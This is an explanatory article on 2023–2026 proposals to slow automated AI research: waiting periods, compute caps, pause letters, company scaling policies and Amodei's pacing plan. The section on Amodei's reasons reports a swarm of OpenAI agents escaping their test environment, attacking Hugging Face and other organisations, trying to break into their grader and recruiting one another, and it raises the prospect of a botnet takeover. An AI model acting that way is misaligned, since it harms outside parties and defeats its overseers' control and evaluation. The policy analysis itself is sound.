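# Proposals to slow automated AI research through international coordination

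## What automated AI research is and what slowing it would mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI by thinking up improvements, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, already hand much of this work to their own models. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and thought competition would keep any one company or country from slowing down alone.

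Limiting "pace" could mean several different rules. A government could restrict the training of a new model, what a company does with the model afterwards, or when the public gets it. Some of these limits would barely slow research because of how companies build models.

### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers (the "weights") to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights in two main stages.

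In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each piece of an enormous body of text, code and images from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Pretraining takes many thousands of chips and usually weeks or months. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts. The algorithm then strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of a recent model's skill at working independently on long tasks comes from this stage.

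Full-sized training runs are too expensive to use as tests, so researchers first try their ideas in many smaller experiments. They might change the network's design, the data mix or how the grader gives credit. Ideas that work go into the next full-sized run.

The main inputs to AI development are chips, data and researchers' work, and researchers' work can partly substitute for chips. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained how in a video that Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a given quality needs 100 units of computing power, a discovery that works as a "4x compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25. The company could instead use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. The multipliers compound, so two such discoveries make the same computing power go 16 times as far. A limit on chips alone would therefore not stop capabilities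 from improving while researchers, human or artificial, kept finding multipliers.

### Once round the research loop

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a classification of the tasks that make up AI research. It has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to sort the company's own use of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools as they go. How much the company uses agents varies greatly by phase.

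Choosing which research idea to try, such as a new way of grading attempts that might teach models to write better code, is still mostly a human job. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August 2026. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, describes a more direct test of this kind of judgement. Anthropic staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed the company's models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, could see how each session had turned out and compared the model's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But these moments were selected because the human had gone wrong. On 127 others, where the researcher's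 next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Next, the idea has to be turned into code, and AI does most of this work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar observation about the major AI companies generally. The engineer states the goal and reviews the result. An automated reviewer also reads the changes, but Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Some of the work is far from routine. Moving Claude to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In the video Willison transcribed, Brown said that an Anthropic model had done it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help.

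Agents then run the experiments, monitoring them and repairing them when they fail. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the single debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. But at OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

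Analysis is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. An agent can do the analysis almost alone when it has a fixed score to raise. Deciding whether a higher score means anything is harder, and OpenAI still lists that as a task for people, along with deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

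If the new grading method holds up, the company uses it in the next large training run. That run produces a better model, which the company's own researchers are usually the first to use. This makes the process a loop, because the model produced in one round is used to do the research in the next.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which each AI model does much of the work of making a more capable successor. "Full" RSI needs no human involvement. Usage varies, which causes some confusion. In June, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its successor autonomously, and wrote that it was "not there yet". By November, Amodei was describing RSI as a broad spectrum. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei places unremarkable jobs at one end, such as writing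 code to filter data, which AI models have done for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding.

OpenAI's research goals mark two points along that spectrum. The company said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Yang, an expert quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), did not consider the present arrangement genuine RSI because people still choose which part of the code to improve and still have to check the output.

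The steps that people still do limit how fast research as a whole can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the total time falls to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of what it was. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the total time would still be one-tenth of what it was, so research would run ten times faster and could go no faster until people gave up some of the last tenth. (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one outside group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in November as a year earlier.) Taking people out entirely would remove that limit. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the AI systems found ways to use it better.

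In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who calls today's partial automation "weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks fully automating the research loop would be a change in kind rather than degree. His reason is partly about safety. Human slowness has so far created an unplanned gap between one model and the next, which researchers have used to probe the new model and develop better tests. Most proposals for pacing amount to deliberately restoring such a gap.

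### What a limit could bind

Regulators could cap the size of training runs, postpone them, or require evidence of safety before they start. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (its tendency to pursue what its developers and users intend). Research continued during the delay. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks the delay slows progress less than its length suggests, because the company can keep collecting ideas and multipliers and start the postponed run with better methods.

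A second possible target is the internal use of a finished model. Under a waiting period, a company may train a new frontier model but may not use it to improve later models until a set time has passed. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days initially. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, and its wording, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), is fairly narrow. It covers only models that advance the frontier, and only their use in research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so the company could presumably use the new model for safety work from the first day. Capabilities research also continues during the wait with the previous model. That model is only slightly behind, as Gould and Bostock point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). In June, the AI researcher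 Jeremy Howard, who opposes slowing down, suggested a stricter version for those who favour it. The company with the top-ranked model would agree never to use that model for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it.

Another option is to cap experiment compute, which would limit the total computing power a company may spend on AI research and development, whichever model does the work. Events at OpenAI in August 2026 show why the total might matter. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that a model named Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that compute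 under a new restriction will flow to other research. This evidence covers only one company and one week, but other companies have the same incentive. Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose that governments plan for this shift and steer the freed resources towards safety research and towards spreading existing AI through the economy.

Delaying a model's public release, the most familiar kind of rule, would do little to slow AI research directly, because the company could still use the model internally. If a law forbade a company to sell a model until an auditor approved it, a company that finished a model in January could start using it the same day to write code and run experiments for the successor. If the auditor approved the model in April, the company would have lost three months of sales but no research time. Companies already appear to use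 their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to Fist and Khan, who worry that faster progress would widen the gap between what a company has and what the public has. A long release review would widen it too. Lost revenue might eventually slow research by leaving less money for chips, but for a company with large reserves this effect would be slow and uncertain. Amodei's draft principles for legislation would accordingly let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

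### Pacing, pause and halt

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping their growth. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, companies would keep training new models but wait before using each one in their research. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Supporters of pacing differ on what they would measure the slowdown against. Amodei wants capabilities to improve more slowly than they do now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the July statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. He sees pacing as a guard against an explosion of progress that has yet to happen.

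A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. OpenAI partially paused its work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of their test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its research systems and monitoring, but it continued other research.

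A halt has no end date. Developers lift it only once stated conditions hold, so much depends on who decides whether they do. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a model reached a "critical" level of capability, until strong safeguards were in place. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that promise in an August 2026 letter to the company, which Mowshowitz reprints, and argued that it was time to halt. By then OpenAI had locked Astra down under its rules for critical capabilities, but it kept developing the model.

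Companies that accept pacing mostly reject stronger measures. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes this to a "collective fatalism" in the industry. On this view, somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause looks impractical and the most anyone can hope for is to slow development somewhat.

### Timeline, June to December 2026

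- 4 June: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* and calls for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Scientific American reported.
- 8 June: OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, propose an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown.
- 28 July: Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports the employees' statement; the list of signatories later reaches 1,386.
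- 6 September: OpenAI announces that it has an automated research intern.
- 12–13 September: Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appears, and within a day the heads of rival companies also call for a slowdown.
- September: The White House announces an incident-reporting hotline with China around a state visit.
- 29 September: President Trump and AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).
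- November: Presidents Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen; Trump says they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- 30 November: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines principles for legislation and announces Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.
- 3 December: The White House says six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

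## Earlier proposals for coordinated limits, 2023 to 2025

In 2022, few people would discuss what the employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for, and many of those who wouldn't discuss it feared that AI might cause human extinction. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, tried to work out why. She had heard that if careful people in the United States slowed down, reckless people elsewhere would build advanced AI first, and that a worldwide agreement to prevent this was hopeless. Some also worried that campaigning for a slowdown would antagonise researchers at AI companies, whose goodwill the safety community wanted.

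Grace thought her colleagues were applying a double standard, because they were willing to try to design a safe superintelligence but thought it unrealistic to persuade companies and governments to wait. She also listed valuable technologies that societies had held back. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have mostly not pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. But most of her examples never seemed likely to give one country a decisive advantage over another, which is what people who expect a race think AI would do.

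Grace answered the race argument with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player uses up 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is an arms race. In a second version, if anyone builds, both players lose 10 and nobody wins anything, so building is always the worse choice. In Grace's middle case, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case both players lose 10. If the rival holds back, a player who builds loses 1 unit on average, so holding back is better. If the rival builds, a player loses 10 by holding back but only 6 on average by building. The best move is therefore to do whatever the other player does. With these payoffs, that holds whenever the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, the game is an arms race again.

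Grace stressed that the numbers were invented. She argued that nobody had shown AI to be an arms race, and that in the middle case two players who can talk to each other might both hold back. She had no strong view on whether to try any particular slowdown, though her first guess was "a strong 'probably'".

### The 2023 pause letter

The idea became front-page news three months later, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts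 would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind among the signatories. Pranksters added some fake early names after the letter leaked. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff explained that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean a training run above some amount of computing power, without giving a figure. They thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They cited the 1970s moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant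 DNA as a precedent, which biologists lifted after agreeing on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

No laboratory paused. FLI suspected that the companies would have liked to but felt they could not while their competitors continued, and the letter gave them no way to check on each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train its next major model within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). A pause would therefore have disrupted the leading company little, at least in its large training runs. Google was still developing its Gemini model and might have had to stop, so it had less reason to join.

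Two weeks after that hearing, Altman and other industry leaders signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority". The 22-word statement, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) prints in full, did not mention a pause.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed as a success. His colleague Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, conceded that the companies had, if anything, sped up, but pointed to a year of government activity, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the first international AI safety summit and the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this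 the letter caused; the EU had been working on its law since 2021.

Critics have since treated the letter as a false alarm. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) says, "Humans are still around". That is a fair reply to anyone who predicted catastrophe within three years, but it does not answer the signatories' main complaint, which was that developers could not understand or reliably control what they were building. Even people who now favour limits disagree about the timing. Amodei, for example, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023.

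### Compute caps and international agencies

The letter left open what exactly to limit and who would enforce it. Later in 2023, several groups offered answers.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, which is very close to what people now call pacing. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new agency could inspect AI systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They rejected an outright stop, which they thought would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

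Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states ban any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10²¹. States would also report where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips, negotiate a protocol for independent inspections and rehearse shutting down a training run. A new international agency would eventually take over enforcement. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

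The cap was much stricter than the pause letter. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Miotti's draft also covered possession and use as well as development. Taken literally, it would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which FLI's letter would have left on the market.

Computing power appealed to these authors because it is physical, and an inspector can find a building full of chips more easily than a new algorithm. In 2023, perhaps 30 organisations in the world could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. However, a cap on computing power is weakened by compute multipliers, which are discoveries that reduce the computation needed to train a system. A single 4x discovery would bring a system that needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP down to 10²⁴, within the cap. Miotti therefore wanted states to review the limits at least once a year and expected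 them to fall. But lowering the cap increases the number of organisations that can reach it, and so the number that inspectors have to watch.

Other proposals were modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A "CERN for AI" would do some or all of the building itself, whereas an agency like the IAEA checks what others build. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed making one highly secure international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the laboratory, and would use export controls to keep AI chips from countries that did not join. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe, and move on to more capable models only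 if it succeeded.

Its designers acknowledged that a single laboratory might slow safety research by pursuing fewer approaches, and that admitting scientists from every member country would make secrets harder to keep. They did not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a milder version that avoided the monopoly, a joint safety project with its own computing power and access to companies' models but no authority to stop anyone else's work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out further variants, from a shared supply of computing power to an international laboratory that trained frontier models. It also noted the case for having several laboratories try different approaches to safety and share what worked.

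Governments adopted none of these designs, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had spoken in favour of a body like the IAEA. Later authors, including those who wrote a far more detailed treaty for a halt, could build on the treaty drafts.

### Promises to stop if a model became dangerous

Some companies offered to limit themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, based on an idea from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would neither deploy it nor train more powerful models until specified safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* calls this an "if-then" commitment. The safeguards were grouped into levels modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Anthropic acknowledged that the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training"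 if capabilities advanced faster than safety measures.

An if-then commitment imposes no limits until a model becomes dangerous, and people who disagree about when that will happen can still support it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with some outside advice. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

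The policies changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included software to block help with chemical and biological weapons. But a company can also change its own rules as its models approach the thresholds those rules set. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

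In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

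Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models had appeared by the time the results came in. The second reason was that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

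Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. It will hold the model back if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also hold back to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Neither case applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, but the 2023 policy had included a duty to pause.

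Anthropic removed the duty before it ever required the company to stop training. OpenAI's promise to halt came closer to being tested with Astra, which the company kept developing. Part of the approach survives in law in California, New York and the EU, which now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces those rules partly to the companies' own policies.

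### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025, FLI organised another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than a temporary pause. The prohibition would stay in force until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the full text.

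The coalition was unusually broad. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. By August 2026, the number of signatures had passed 134,000.

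The ban proposed in the statement would be hard to apply. Somebody would have to judge in advance whether a planned model would be superintelligent, and a developer could say that each new model was not. A compute cap is easier to apply because an official can ask how much computing power a training run will use. The signatories also did not name anyone to decide when scientists agreed or the public had accepted the risk. A poll quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. That suggests a good deal of public support for the ban, but no government has enacted one.

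| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long | Who would enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they failed | No laboratory paused |
| OpenAI founders' growth limit, May 2023 | Yearly growth in frontier capability | No end date | A new international organisation | No agreement; similar ideas returned in 2026 |
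| MAGIC, October 2023 | Advanced AI development outside one laboratory | No end date | Member states, through cloud companies and chip controls | Governments did not take it up |
| Compute-cap treaty, November 2023 | AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Until an agency had compelling evidence of safety | States, then an international agency | Governments did not take it up |
| Company policies and Seoul pledges, 2023–24 | Models past a danger threshold | Until safeguards were adequate | Each company | Better safeguards; Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in 2026 |
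| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Over 134,000 signatures; no ban |

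## The case for pacing by agreement

The people who called for a prohibition in October 2025 wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Nine months later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less: they wanted governments to help create a way to slow development, and left open when it should be used. Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, went further in September and argued that companies should already be slowing down. By the end of November he had outlined a law. The heads of rival companies agreed with the general idea within hours, but have committed to much less of the detail.

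### The July statement

Anthropic's June essay and OpenAI's June plan had already called for an option to slow frontier development. The signatories argued for such an option because AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict how much faster progress would then become. They said society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but that nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow all companies and countries together. They asked only for help developing those tools, building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models.

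People can sign a request like that for different reasons. Someone who doubts that automation will speed up research much can still want the tools to exist in case it does. But the signatories have not agreed on how far to slow down, what should trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

By mid-September, 1,386 employees had signed. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. These people direct the research that they want someone to be able to slow, whereas the best-known signatories of the 2023 pause letter mostly worked outside the leading laboratories. The reason they give for not slowing it themselves is the competitive pressure described in the statement.

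The signatories agreed on common wording, but their personal comments range from calls for a slowdown to support for precautionary measures. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the point at which AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, expected enormous benefits from the coming "intelligence explosion" and wanted tools for pacing the riskiest capabilities to be built "before we need them".

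Others were more concerned with who should act. Sutskever thought pacing would work only if it was international, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help make the possible need to coordinate common knowledge, meaning that each company would know the others saw it too, and that they all knew this. He wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who described himself as a foreign national, thought US support was essential to "the liberties of the free world".

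### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

In July, Amodei had signed a request for the means to slow down. In September, he called for a slowdown itself, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He said two developments had convinced him.

One was the speed of progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If companies let this continue unchecked, it could move faster than their ability to understand and control the systems they were building. He thought they should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

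The other was the attack on Hugging Face and other organisations by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (many copies working together), which had led the company to pause part of its work. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the grader that scored their work. Because training rewards high scores, a model can learn to pursue the score instead of the task. Citing an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) mentions an analysis that found an agent had recruited others.

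The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could be catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had simply been careless. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

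The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate on harmful actions nobody requested. It is much weaker evidence of when they could do so on the scale Amodei fears, and he gave no calculation to support his figure of six to twelve months. His case depends on the two developments together. If progress were slow, OpenAI and its rivals could study and correct a failure like this one before building anything much stronger, but at the present speed they may not have time.

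Amodei did not think a slowdown would have been useful in 2023, because he could not see what anyone would have done with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to debate how society should use the technology.

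Amodei still opposes stopping. In his November essay, he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also thinks delay would harm people, because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

This argument assumes, as Amodei does, that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that time spent on that work makes the outcome safer. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In that picture, slowing down would only postpone the roll. He wrote that with the right choices, "we can make [the risks] very small". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

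Many supporters of a longer halt accept that care reduces risk but doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland, for example, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt is therefore about how hard alignment is.

### The September plan

Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing. He did not insist on taking them strictly in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

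The first step is to place embedded evaluators in each frontier company. These are outside assessors, from an organisation such as METR, with access similar to an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

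The evaluators come first because any promise to pace needs somebody to check it, though they would not slow anything down themselves. If two companies agreed not to use their newest models for research, neither could see from outside whether the other was complying. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require every frontier company to do the same.

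Amodei hopes that going first will also influence other companies, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for evaluators, who barely slow a company down. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, because a company that copies a slower rival loses research time. Amodei therefore wants the slowdown to be coordinated.

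In step two, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need help from governments for some forms of coordination, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for good reasons.

According to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei offered two ways of setting the limits. One was to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. The other was to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a threshold, a model with a given dangerous capability may not proceed until someone has certified the evidence that it is safe.

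Suppose an agency sets a checkpoint at the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and a company finds that its new model can do this. The company must then show, for example, that thieves could not steal the model's weights and that the model reliably refuses to help attackers. It can continue development only once the agency accepts the evidence. Companies' own "if-then" commitments had the same structure, but each company set its own thresholds and could change them. A common checkpoint is meant to take that choice away from the company.

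In step three, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult. He also wants the US to keep its export controls on China during negotiations.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on China. In November Amodei noted that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of it. Take the upper figure, and suppose that US companies halve their speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. After 24 months the Chinese have caught up, and the Americans are 12 months behind where they would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead, but the delay is still 12 months when it runs out. Democracies acting alone can therefore buy about as much time as their lead, six to twelve months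 on these figures. Getting the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would mean keeping China from advancing at its present speed, by agreement or through export controls, or else accepting the loss of the lead. (The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, they would slow down somewhat too.)

### Four levels of global agreement

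Amodei set out four levels of agreement that rival governments might reach, in order of increasing difficulty.

1. Governments ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or letting users produce them. He thought this the most feasible.
2. Governments agree to have models tested before release for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body. He expected this to be more difficult.
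3. Governments set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. In his view this would be harder still.
4. Governments agree to a full pause, which he regards as infeasible and does not want.

The two levels he considers most feasible would do little to slow automated AI research. A ban on making biological weapons restricts what users may do with a model, and a company can continue its research while a model waits for a release test. Only a speed limit or a pause would do what the July signatories intended. The first two levels might still be useful as practice, since governments that had learned to test models together would find it easier to negotiate a more difficult agreement.

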